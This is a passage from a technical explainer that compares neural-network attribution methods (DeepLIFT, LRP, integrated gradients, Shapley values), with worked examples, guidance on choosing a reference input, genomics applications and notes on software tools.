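The 2016 preprint already had a rule for the maximum, which assigns the whole change in the maximum to the input that is now largest. This can assign the change to an input that hasn't changed. Suppose a pooling region contains 4 and 5 on the reference and 4 and 1 on the input. The maximum falls from 5 to 4, and the rule assigns this change of −1 to the first value, which is now the largest. That value's difference from the reference is 0, so its multiplier would be −1 divided by 0, which is undefined.

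Captum avoids this by comparing the largest values in the two passes. If the maximum rises from its reference value, the input that is now largest gets the whole change, and if it falls, the input that was largest on the reference gets it. In the example, the second value gets −1. The rule never divides by zero, because the input that gets the change must itself have risen if the maximum rose, or fallen if the maximum fell. Kundaje Lab describes the same approach in DeepSHAP, a widely used implementation that averages DeepLIFT scores over several references.

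Koenen and Wright offer a different workaround in innsight, which lets users treat the maximum as an average in the backward pass. This avoids choosing a single winning input, but the average and the maximum can change by different amounts. In the example, the average falls by 2 while the maximum falls by 1, so contributions calculated for the average would add up to the wrong total.

Recurrent networks pose a problem because common designs such as the LSTM multiply activations together. One activation acts as a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of another value passes through. The Linear rule does not apply to such a product, because both factors vary, and Rescale does not apply because there are two inputs. The 2016 preprint suggests using the average of the other factor's present and reference values as the multiplier. If p = v·g, this gives

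m(v, p) = (g + g⁰)/2 and m(g, p) = (v + v⁰)/2

Suppose that the value v rises from 0 to 4 while the gate g opens from 0.5 to 1, so the product rises from 0 to 4. Kundaje Lab compares several implementations, and their rules for products give the following contributions here:

| Treatment of the product | Value | Gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of present and reference values (DeepSHAP) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
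| gate as a fixed weight (Poerner and colleagues) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ordinary gradients (DeepExplain) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

With ordinary gradients, summation-to-delta fails. The other two treatments give the right total but credit the gate differently. Treating the gate as a weight leaves its role in letting a value through out of the explanation, even if the gate is what distinguishes the input from the reference. The Kundaje Lab recommends DeepSHAP for models with such products, but has not studied whether treating gates as weights is appropriate.

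Captum uses the averaging rule for products and extends it to products of matrices. However, it can't apply the rule to the gates inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU layers, so users must first write these layers out as separate operations.

Most later tools implement DeepLIFT by modifying the gradient calculation. Captum, for instance, runs the input and the reference through the network together and stores both sets of values at each nonlinearity. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope with Δy/Δx but keeps the slope if Δx is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. It then multiplies the result for each input by that input's difference from the reference. It can also report the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output, which lets a user detect an operation that Captum handles incorrectly.

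This design makes it easy to support many architectures but is a poor fit for RevealCancel. A gradient calculation carries one number back to each neuron, and RevealCancel needs two, one for the positive part and one for the negative part. According to Kundaje Lab, neither DeepSHAP nor DeepExplain supports it. As of June 2026, Captum's developers still listed it as planned for a later release. Innsight and the original code offer both Rescale and RevealCancel, but Kundaje Lab last reports testing the original code with TensorFlow 1.14, released in 2019. A DeepLIFT score from one of the common Python tools is therefore usually a Rescale score, so the failure on the minimum still applies.

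Captum handles the minimum better when a model calls PyTorch's own function for the minimum of two values. It then averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change, so at (5, 3) each input gets 1.5. If the model computes the same minimum with a ReLU, Captum applies Rescale and the scores are 0 and 3.

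## Choosing the reference input

DeepLIFT scores explain why the network's output on an input differs from its output on the reference. The scores can therefore change with the reference, even if the network and the input stay the same.

With the reference (0, 0), the Rescale scores in the example network were 2/3 for x1 and 7/3 for x2. With (1, 1) instead, the two forward passes give:

| | reference | input | difference |
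|---|---|---|---|
| sum in h1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| h1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| sum in h2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| h2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both ReLUs now have a multiplier of 1, so the multipliers of the inputs are

m(x1, y) = 2 − 1 = 1

m(x2, y) = −1 + 3 = 2

x1 rose from 1 to 2, so it contributes 1. x2 is 1 on both the reference and the input, so it contributes 2 × 0 = 0, and x1 gets the whole rise from 2 to 3. The input with 3.5 times the other's score now has no score at all. That is the right answer to the new question, because x2 is not part of what changed. But anyone who takes the 0 to mean that the network ignores x2 is mistaken, since its multiplier is twice that of x1.

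Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They expect the answer to depend on knowledge of the field and sometimes to involve several references.

### What each reference treats as absent

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced DeepSHAP, describes the reference value as a "typical uninformative background value". Zero is the usual choice, and it works best when the input's background is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues use it for images of handwritten digits, where the black background has a value of zero.

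In some inputs, zero can carry information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts health risks partly from blood sugar. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but it gets a score of 0 if the reference is also 0. The article is about integrated gradients, but the same thing happens in DeepLIFT, because both methods multiply by the difference from the reference. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) proves this for every method of that form. If the reference is a black image, the pixels of a black object therefore get a score of 0, however much the classifier relies on them. A reference of any other single colour has the same problem with objects of that colour.

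Categorical features are a further problem. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that if a feature's four categories are coded 0, 1, 2 and 3, then 0 is one of the categories and doesn't mean that the feature is missing.

A blurred copy of the image treats fine detail as absent and keeps the overall colours. No single colour always scores near zero, but a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring, so the middle of a large, even surface tends to score low while edges and textures score high. Another option is an image in which each pixel is as different as possible from the corresponding input pixel. No pixel then scores near zero just because it matches the reference, but such an image contains a lot of information about the original, so it's hard to regard it as an absence of anything. Random noise contains no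 information about the original, but some input pixels will match it by chance and score near zero.

### Averaging over references in DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP reduces the influence of any one reference by using a sample of them, called the background. It runs DeepLIFT against each reference and averages the scores:

φᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) · Σᵣ φᵢ(x, r)

Here D is the background and φᵢ(x, r) is the score of input i against reference r. Each set of scores adds up to f(x) − f(r), so the averaged scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the background. They therefore explain why the output differs from that average.

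According to Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, the first version of DeepSHAP took a shortcut. It averaged the background inputs and used the result as a single reference. This gives the same scores in a linear model but not in a nonlinear one. In the example network, with a background of (0, 0) and (2, 0), the two procedures even disagree about which input matters more:

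| Reference | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2/3 | 7/3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average of the two sets of scores | 1/3 | 7/6 | 3/2 |
| the mean input, (1, 0) | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The totals differ because the output on the mean input is 1, while the mean of the two outputs is 3/2. An input can also change and still score zero. In the second row, x2 rose from 0 to 1, which lowered h1 by 1 and raised h2 by 1.

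Chen and colleagues choose the background to suit the question they want to answer. They trained a network to predict death within fifteen years from American health survey data and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the whole survey population, his age and sex got much of the credit. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations are correct, but the second is closer to what an epidemiologist would want to know. To find such groups automatically, they cluster the training data by features that people can't change, such as age and sex, and compare each person with their own cluster.

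DeepLIFT's chain rule can be extended to a series of separate models, where one model's output is another's input. Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score. An applicant's score of 700, against a reference of 600, contributes 0.2 to the bank's output, so the multiplier is 0.2/100 = 0.002 per point. If payment history accounts for 60 of the 100 points and account age for 40, their contributions to the bank's output are 0.12 and 0.08. The models don't all have to be neural networks, and each stage can use any attribution method whose scores are complete. The bank and the credit agency can keep their models secret from each other, but they must agree on the references.

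This rule can also miss features that affect the score. If the applicant's credit score equals the reference score, it passes no contribution back to the features behind the score, even if a bad payment history and a long account history have cancelled each other out. Averaging over a varied set of references makes this unlikely to happen for every reference.

### How much the reference changes the results

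Chen and colleagues measured the blind spot on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using a network with 75.56 per cent test accuracy. They compared scores from a single black reference with scores averaged over 1,000 random training images used as references. Dark pixels were common in the image, but the black reference gave them little of the total attribution, while the averaged scores gave them a large share. In a related test on handwritten zeros, the averaged scores showed that the empty centre of the digit counted towards the classification, whereas a blank reference would have given those pixels a score of zero.

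The same bias appears with other colours. *A-FMI* (2021) compared DeepLIFT heatmaps for black, white and random references. With a white reference, the scores for a picture of a white dog fell mainly on the black background. With a black reference, the scores for a picture of green apples fell mainly on the white background. These are individual pictures from a paper promoting a rival method, but they show the bias expected from the difference term.

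The choice of reference can have a large effect on explanations of decisions that affect people. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) explained the same loan applicants repeatedly with different references and found that changing the reference could alter an explanation as much as the applicant's profile did. Restricting the references to a narrow range made the explanations more consistent, but that doesn't show the range was right, because using the same arbitrary reference every time would also produce consistent explanations.

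Haug and colleagues tested which references work best for tabular data. On five datasets with between 11 and 561 features, they replaced the highest-scoring features with noise and measured how much the classifier's accuracy (F1 score) fell. Constant, blurred and Gaussian references did well, as did the average of a training sample. References drawn uniformly from each feature's range, and those as far as possible from the input, often did little or no better than a random ranking. Haug and colleagues suggest that a reference should resemble real data. This may also explain why constants did well. They had shifted every continuous feature to have a mean of zero, so a constant of zero would have been an average value.

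The ranking doesn't hold for images, where *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that uniform noise was among the best references in a similar test on 1,000 photographs. The results also depend on how the test removes features, since blurred references did especially well when it removed pixels by blurring them. Chen and colleagues' test on the health survey has the same weakness. It replaced features with the average for older men, and references drawn from older men did best. This confirms that the scores explain predictions relative to older men, but not that older men are a better comparison group.

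### References and motif discovery in DNA

Researchers mainly use DeepLIFT in genomics to explain models that predict the activity of regulatory DNA. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns in this DNA, called motifs, and so help switch genes on or off. The usual aim is to find out which motifs a model has learned.

DNA has no obvious blank sequence to use as a reference. One option is to set all four numbers that encode each letter to zero, which stands for an unknown letter. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants*, a study of genetic variants and Alzheimer's disease, used this reference with DeepSHAP. An all-zero reference can mislead if the training data contained no unknown letters.

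Shrikumar and colleagues also used the background frequencies of the letters, for example 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T. With the weights from the earlier example (7, 6, 5 and 6), an A then contributes

7 − (0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 6) = 0.9

which is how much better it is than an average letter. But no real sequence is 30 per cent A at every position, so the network's reaction to this reference may not resemble anything it does on DNA.

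Most recent papers instead use a dinucleotide shuffle of the input sequence, which preserves the number of times each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. According to *UniChrom*, which models contacts between distant stretches of DNA, this keeps the general composition of the sequence but breaks up its motifs. The scores then show how the order of the letters contributes to the model's output. A model that responded only to the proportion of G and C would give the same output for the original sequence and every shuffle, so its scores would add up to zero.

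Researchers average scores over several shuffles because a single shuffle isn't enough. If all four letters are equally common, about a quarter of the positions will keep the same letter and get a score of zero. A shuffle can also create a motif by accident. There is no standard number of shuffles. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* and *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* used 20 for each sequence, while *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* and *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development* used 100. If the shuffles are independent, going from 20 to 100 would reduce the random error in the average by a factor of about 2.2.

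*Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* used a different background, made up of shuffled copies of 100 randomly chosen regulatory sequences. Since these don't share the input's composition, the scores for a sequence unusually rich in G and C can reflect that composition as well as its motifs. Some papers also change the reference when comparing methods, without drawing attention to it. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) used 10 shuffles for DeepLIFT but an all-zero reference for integrated gradients, so any difference between the two sets of scores could come from the method or the reference.

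Researchers can also use the blind spot deliberately. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* applied a related method to sequences with masked stretches and copied those stretches unchanged into every reference, so they automatically scored zero.

Once every letter has a score, researchers use a program called TF-MoDISco to look for motifs. It collects short, high-scoring stretches called seqlets from thousands of sequences, aligns them and groups similar ones. Each group yields a motif, which researchers compare with databases of known motifs. *Multiple instance fine-mapping*, which predicts the variants that affect gene regulation, used 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative seqlets.

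In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) show how this procedure can reveal that a model has learned an artefact. They trained networks on data from experiments in which an enzyme cuts accessible DNA. For each region, the network predicts the total number of cuts and how they are distributed. They applied DeepLIFT to each prediction separately for 30,000 regions, then used TF-MoDISco to extract motifs. The motifs for the total matched well-known transcription factors. Several motifs for the distribution matched none, and the leading ones resembled the sequences that the enzyme prefers to cut.

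Pampari and colleagues supported the finding with more than the scores. They trained a second model only on background regions, where the enzyme's preferences should dominate. In accessible regions, this model predicted the distribution of cuts well but not the total, for which its predictions had a correlation of −0.16 with the measurements. They then built the final model to separate the enzyme's influence from that of the DNA motifs.

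Other groups check their scores by changing the sequence. The cerebellum study also mutated every position to each of the other letters and recorded the change in the prediction. *Multiple instance fine-mapping* replaced letters in motifs that raised its predictions with letters from motifs that lowered them, then reran the model. These checks matter because a shuffled reference changes many letters at once, while a mutation changes only one.

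### The reference implied by LRP

LRP takes no explicit reference, but its rules still compare each input with an implicit one. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes methods without an explicit reference as measuring effects "with respect to zero or another implicitly defined baseline". For LRP-0 the baseline is zero, since an input of zero adds nothing to any sum and so receives no relevance. Koenen and Wright say the same of gradient×input, and warn that zero may be far from neutral or unlike any real data.

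What zero means depends on how the user prepared the data. Suppose we subtract 1 from both inputs of the example network and adjust the biases to compensate:

h1 = ReLU(2·u1 − u2)

h2 = ReLU(−u1 + 3·u2 + 2)

where u1 = x1 − 1 and u2 = x2 − 1. The output is the same for every input, and (2, 1) becomes (1, 0). LRP-0 gave scores of 2 and 2 before the shift. Now it gives 1 and 0, and the bias of h2 holds the remaining 2. These are exactly the DeepLIFT scores for the reference (1, 1), and the bias holds the output on that reference. The match is exact because neither ReLU switches off between the two points. In the same way, when a program subtracts the average colour from every photograph, LRP-0 compares pixels with that colour instead of with black.

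The three input-layer rules, by contrast, give the same scores after such a shift. The w-squared and flat rules ignore the input values, and the z-B rule uses only their distances from the bounds, which shift with the inputs. All three can also assign relevance to an input of zero. Only some LRP rules, then, always give zero to a feature at its reference value, although *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* lists LRP among the methods that always do so. With the z-B rule, the user still has to choose the bounds.

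The root points of deep Taylor decomposition are more like references, but each neuron has its own. Under the z-plus rule, h1 compares the input (2, 1) with (1, 1), while h2 compares it with (2, 2/3). The network's output is 2 at the first root point and 7/3 at the second. The scores add up to 3, so they don't explain the difference between the output at (2, 1) and the output at either root point. A z-plus heatmap can't explain why the network gave one output instead of another, because it doesn't compare the input with a single reference.

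## How LRP and DeepLIFT relate to gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

The formulas of LRP and DeepLIFT divide scores in proportion to contributions and contain no derivatives. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule are nevertheless equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the slope of each nonlinear function replaced by a different factor. Both methods then have the same form as gradient×input, so we can compare them by looking at that factor.

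### Replacing the slope of each nonlinearity

Let f be a neuron's nonlinear function, z its weighted sum on the input and z⁰ its weighted sum on the reference. The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Factor used in place of the slope | Multiply the result by |
|---|---|---|
| gradient×input | f′(z), the slope itself | xᵢ |
| epsilon-LRP | f(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ |

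In the example network at (2, 1), both hidden neurons have an LRP factor of 1. With the reference (0, 0), their Rescale factors are the multipliers from the DeepLIFT section, 2/3 for h1 and 1 for h2. The modified derivatives are therefore (1, 2) for LRP and (1/3, 7/3) for Rescale. Multiplying them by the input gives the same scores as before, (2, 2) for LRP and (2/3, 7/3) for Rescale.

The proof for LRP works down from the output by induction. Let Dₖ be the modified derivative of the output with respect to the activation aₖ of neuron k. The claim is that Rₖ = aₖ·Dₖ at every neuron. It holds at the output, where the relevance is the activation and the derivative is 1. If it holds in one layer, the proportional rule gives a neuron i in the layer below

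Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢ·wᵢₖ / zₖ) · aₖ·Dₖ = aᵢ · Σₖ wᵢₖ · (aₖ / zₖ) · Dₖ

Since aₖ = f(zₖ), aₖ/zₖ is the LRP factor. The last sum is the chain rule with that factor in place of the slope, so it equals Dᵢ. The claim therefore holds in the layer below and, by the same argument, in every layer down to the inputs.

The proof assumes that ε is too small to matter and that each bias keeps its share of the relevance. (The paper's general formula prints the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once per input. The proof counts it once, which is correct.)

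The Rescale rule needs less proof because DeepLIFT's multipliers already follow the chain rule, and the Rescale multiplier for a nonlinear function is the factor in the table.

The result covers fully connected layers, convolutional layers, and recurrent layers that don't multiply activations together. It doesn't cover the gamma rule, which also changes the weights, or RevealCancel, which needs two factors at each neuron.

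### Software and licence terms

Deep learning libraries already compute derivatives, so a user can compute LRP scores by overriding only the derivative of each nonlinear function. Ancona and colleagues do this in TensorFlow with five lines of code. Their function returns `grad * op_out / (op_in + eps)`, where `grad` is the value passed back from the layer above, and `op_in` and `op_out` are the nonlinear function's input and output. An ordinary gradient call then returns a result that, multiplied by the network's input, gives the LRP scores.

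That code always adds `eps` to the sum, whereas the epsilon rule subtracts it when the sum is negative. The code would therefore divide by almost zero for a tanh neuron whose sum is close to −`eps`. This is rarely a problem for ReLU neurons, because their output is zero for negative sums.

Zennit implements LRP in PyTorch by attaching hooks to a model's modules. These hooks replace the usual backward pass with LRP rules, and Zennit's composites choose the rule for each layer by its name or type. Zennit's *Getting started* guide warns that this works only if the whole model, including its activation functions, is built from PyTorch modules. The hooks can't attach to a ReLU written as a plain function call.

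*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* describes LXT, a library with two implementations of LRP for transformer models. The recommended one patches the model so that an ordinary gradient calculation returns the modified derivatives. Multiplying any layer's activations by these derivatives then gives that layer's relevance, as in the induction proof. The other implementation propagates the relevance itself and is slower. The library supports Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and image transformers, but its attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed towards the first token. For DeepLIFT, the main tools are still Captum and DeepSHAP in Python and innsight in R.

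LXT's page also says that LRP is patented and free of charge only for personal and scientific use. It attributes this restriction to the BSD 3-clause licence, but the standard version of that licence allows commercial use. A company that wants to use LRP should therefore read the code's licence file and check the status of the patent.

### When the methods give the same scores

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative, the same as the slope. Epsilon-LRP therefore equals gradient×input in a network with only ReLU nonlinearities, under the proof's two assumptions that ε is negligible and that the denominator includes the bias. In the example network, setting ε = 1 in the hidden layer changed the scores from (2, 2) to (5/3, 5/6), and leaving the bias out of the denominator changed them to (2/3, 7/3).

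Shrikumar and colleagues describe the original LRP rules as equivalent to gradient×input "within a scaling factor". Such a factor appears, for example, when both methods explain a probability instead of the logit. In the example network, a sigmoid turns the logit of 3 into a probability of 0.953. LRP-0 then multiplies each input's logit score by 0.953/3, which gives 0.635, while gradient×input multiplies it by the sigmoid's slope at 3, about 0.045, which gives 0.090. The LRP scores are about seven times as large, but the relative sizes of the scores are the same in both methods.

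Epsilon-LRP equals Rescale with an all-zero reference if the network has no biases and every nonlinear function satisfies f(0) = 0. Every sum and activation is then zero on the reference, so the Rescale factor reduces to f(z)/z. Even under these conditions, the scores can still differ from gradient×input. For y = tanh(x) at x = 2, LRP and Rescale both assign x the whole output of 0.96, while gradient×input assigns it 0.14 because the curve is almost flat there.

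*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, states without conditions that Rescale "is equivalent to" gradient×input, citing Ancona and colleagues. The saturated network from the DeepLIFT section is a counterexample. At (1, 1), Rescale gives each input 1/2 and gradient×input gives each input 0.

### Why LRP breaks down with sigmoids

A sigmoid outputs 1/2 when its input is 0, so f(z)/z grows without limit in magnitude as z approaches zero. The ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, although the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25 at both points. Suppose one input contributes 1 to the neuron's sum and another contributes −0.99. The sum is 0.01, the activation is 0.5025, and if the relevance equals the activation, the messages are 50.25 and −49.75. They add up to the activation, but a small change that pushes the sum below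 zero reverses both signs.

Softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, is about 0.69 at zero and has the same problem. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores with either function in networks trained on handwritten digits. They suspect that these large factors caused the scores to concentrate on a few pixels.

The ratio f(z)/z is the average slope of f between 0 and z only when f(0) = 0, as with a ReLU or tanh. In that case, it can't exceed the function's steepest slope. Rescale subtracts the function's value at the reference, so its factor is always an average slope, which for a sigmoid never exceeds 0.25. LRP users can get a similar bound by subtracting 1/2 from the sigmoid and adjusting the next layer's biases to compensate. This changes the scores but not the network's output.

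Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that LRP has given interesting results on LSTMs, which contain sigmoids, when researchers avoided the problematic functions and added a rule for products. With these changes, LRP no longer fits the modified chain rule and needs its own implementation.

### Integrated gradients and Rescale

Rescale averages the slope of each nonlinear function separately. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network along the straight line from the reference to the input:

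IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x⁰ + t·(x − x⁰)) dt

In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2t, t). The sum in h1 is 3t − 1, so h1 switches on at t = 1/3, while h2 is on from the start. The gradient is (−1, 3) for the first third of the line and (1, 2) for the rest, so its average is (1/3, 7/3). Multiplying by the input gives (2/3, 7/3), the same result as Rescale gives.

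The two methods agree because the sum in each hidden neuron changes at a constant rate along the line. Neuron h1 is on for two thirds of the line, so its average slope is 2/3, which is its Rescale factor. The same argument works for any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, with any reference.

It fails once there is a second nonlinear layer. Suppose we add an outer ReLU to the example:

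Y = ReLU(y − 2)

Y is 0 on the reference and 1 on the input. The sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −2 to 1, so its Rescale factor is 1/3 and the Rescale scores become (2/9, 7/9). For integrated gradients, y = 4t − 1 once h1 is on, so y reaches 2 and the outer ReLU turns on at t = 3/4. The gradient of Y is zero before that point and (1, 2) over the last quarter of the line. Multiplying each input by its gradient and by 1/4 gives x1 a score of 2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/2 and x2 a score of 1 × 2 × 1/4 = 1/2.

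Rescale multiplies the average slope of the outer ReLU by the average slope of h1. The average for h1 includes the first third of the line, where h1 is off, even though the outer ReLU is also off there and h1 cannot affect Y. Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point before averaging, so only the last quarter of the line contributes to the result. Ancona and colleagues note that the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes Rescale as layer-wise integrated gradients, because the two methods agree within each layer.

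Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale was a good, faster approximation of integrated gradients in most of their experiments, especially on simple models. Integrated gradients is slower because approximating the integral requires evaluating the gradient at many points. If we divide the line in the deeper example into five equal intervals and use their midpoints, only the last midpoint, t = 0.9, falls in the final quarter. Each score is then 0.4, so the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 intervals, both scores are 0.5. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues got comparable results with five and ten intervals, so a few points may be enough for some networks. Users can check whether they have used enough points by comparing the total of the scores with the change in the output.

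In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same attributions as gradient×input, LRP-0 and Rescale. Moving along the straight line from zero to the input scales every unit's weighted sum by the same positive factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays constant. If we remove the bias of −1 from h1, the output at (2, 1) is 4 and all four methods give (2, 2). This is also why they all gave the whole minimum to the smaller input in the DeepLIFT section.

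### Products of activations

The modified chain rule can lose completeness when a network multiplies two activations. Ancona and colleagues give the example

h = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2)

At (2, 1), both factors of the product are 1, so h = 1. At the reference (0, 0), both factors are 0, so h = 0. The first ReLU has a Rescale factor of 1/2, because its sum rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. The second has a factor of 1. The formulation by Ancona and colleagues uses the ordinary derivative for the product, which is the value of the other factor, here 1. The scores are therefore

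x1: 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1

x2: 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

They add up to 2, but the output changed by only 1. Each derivative holds the other factor at 1, although both factors started at 0. Integrated gradients accounts for both factors growing and gives 3/4 to x1 and 1/4 to x2, which add up to 1.

DeepLIFT can avoid the error by using the averaging rule for products described earlier. Both factors average 1/2 here, so each input gets an attribution of 1/2 and completeness holds again. Ancona and colleagues' advice to avoid DeepLIFT on networks with gates therefore applies to the version they analysed, not to every implementation.

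### Shapley values and RevealCancel

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs away from the reference together. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, switch them from their reference values to their actual values one at a time. An input's score is the change in the output when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] · [ f(x_{S∪{i}}) − f(x_S) ]

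Here n is the number of inputs, and S runs over every set of inputs that doesn't contain i. In x_S, the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have their reference values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In the example network, the inputs x1 and x2 can be added in two orders. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 3, and the other then leaves it at 3. Each input contributes 3 in one order and 0 in the other, so the Shapley values, which average over the orders, are (3/2, 3/2).

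Shapley values are the only scores that meet all four of the following conditions:

- The scores add up to the change in the output.
- Inputs with interchangeable effects get equal scores.
- An input that never affects the output gets zero.
- The scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

The first two conditions are enough to determine the scores in the example, because x1 and x2 each produce 3 on their own. The disadvantage is the amount of computation. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations of reference and actual values to evaluate, and each additional input doubles that number.

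Leave-one-out measures only the effect of adding an input last, so it gives (0, 0). Ancona and colleagues show that this score also equals the input multiplied by its average derivative as that input alone moves from zero to its actual value. With x2 fixed at 1, the derivative with respect to x1 is −1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, and 1 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average is zero, although x1 affects the output at almost every point on the way.

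Shrikumar and colleagues present DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values and RevealCancel as a better one. On the example network, RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values. Each hidden neuron has one positive and one negative contribution, so averaging over the order of these contributions is the same as averaging over the order of the two inputs. The output is the sum of the hidden neurons, so the match also holds for the output by the fourth condition.

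RevealCancel can differ from the Shapley values when several contributions to a neuron have the same sign. In the saturated network at (3, 1), RevealCancel gave 3/4 and 1/4, but the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

Depth can also make RevealCancel's scores differ from the Shapley values. Suppose the example network's output were ReLU(h1 − h2), which is 1 at (2, 1). With x1 alone it would be 3, and with x2 alone it would be 0. The Shapley values are therefore 2 and −1, while RevealCancel gives 2.375 and −1.375. At the outer ReLU, RevealCancel evaluates the case where h1 has its actual value of 2 but h2 is still 0. No order of switching the two inputs produces that state, because x1 alone makes h1 equal to 3, and x2 alone leaves it at 0.

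### All the scores on the example network

The table gives the scores at (2, 1), where the output is 3. Methods that need a reference use (0, 0). For some LRP rules the totals differ from 3, because they include only the inputs and the remainder goes to the bias or the stabiliser.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| gradient×input and LRP-0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| epsilon rule, ε = 1 in the hidden layer | 5/3 | 5/6 | 5/2 |
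| LRP-0, bias shared equally | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3 |
| LRP-0, bias left out of the denominator | 2/3 | 7/3 | 3 |
| alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| z-plus rule | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| gamma rule, γ = 1 | 13/6 | 7/6 | 10/3 |
| z-B rule, inputs between 0 and 3 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 3 |
| w-squared rule | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3 |
| flat rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Taylor expansion around the nearest root | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3 |
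| DeepLIFT Rescale | 2/3 | 7/3 | 3 |
| integrated gradients | 2/3 | 7/3 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3 |
| leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the matches are coincidences. At (4, 2), the output is 7 but the gradient is still (1, 2), so its entries no longer sum to the output. RevealCancel and the Shapley values both become (4, 3), while LRP-0 with an equally shared bias gives (3.5, 3.5).

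The methods rank the inputs differently, even though the network has only two hidden neurons and we know all its weights. Most of the LRP rules rank x1 higher, while Rescale and integrated gradients rank x2 higher. Each method's ranking therefore depends on how the method divides the output as well as on the network.

### What the Taylor-based comparisons add

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* makes these disagreements easier to describe. In the opening section's example, x1 and x2 each produce 3 alone, and their joint effect is −3. Each input's score is 3 minus its share of that loss. Shapley values and RevealCancel assign half of the loss to each input. Rescale and integrated gradients assign 7/9 to x1 and 2/9 to x2, and the z-plus rule assigns 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. Leave-one-out assigns the whole loss to each input, so both score 0.

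The paper derives general formulas for these shares from a Taylor expansion around the reference. Shapley values divide each joint effect equally among the inputs involved, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents. For example, the function x1²·x2 has an output of 12 at (2, 3), all of it a joint effect. Shapley values give 6 to each input, integrated gradients gives 8 to x1 and 4 to x2 because their exponents are 2 and 1, and leave-one-out gives 12 to each.

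The paper then evaluates the methods against three principles. A method should leave little of the expansion unexplained, assign each effect only to the inputs involved in it, and distribute every effect exactly once. Rescale, RevealCancel, integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all three. Gradient×input and epsilon-LRP fail the first because they use only first-order terms. The alpha-beta and z-plus rules fail the second because they can assign inputs that raised a neuron's sum a joint effect of the inputs that lowered it. Leave-one-out fails the third.

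This is weaker support for DeepLIFT than it appears. The theorems about Rescale, RevealCancel and the alpha-beta rule cover only one layer at a time, and the paper's numerical check of its formulas left out every method that works backwards through the layers. Rescale and integrated gradients have the same formula within one layer, but when the example had a second nonlinear layer, Rescale gave (2/9, 7/9) and integrated gradients gave (1/2, 1/2). A ReLU has no Taylor expansion at the point where it switches on, so the paper analyzes ReLU networks by approximating ReLU with softplus. The paper cautions that satisfying its principles doesn't make a method ideal.

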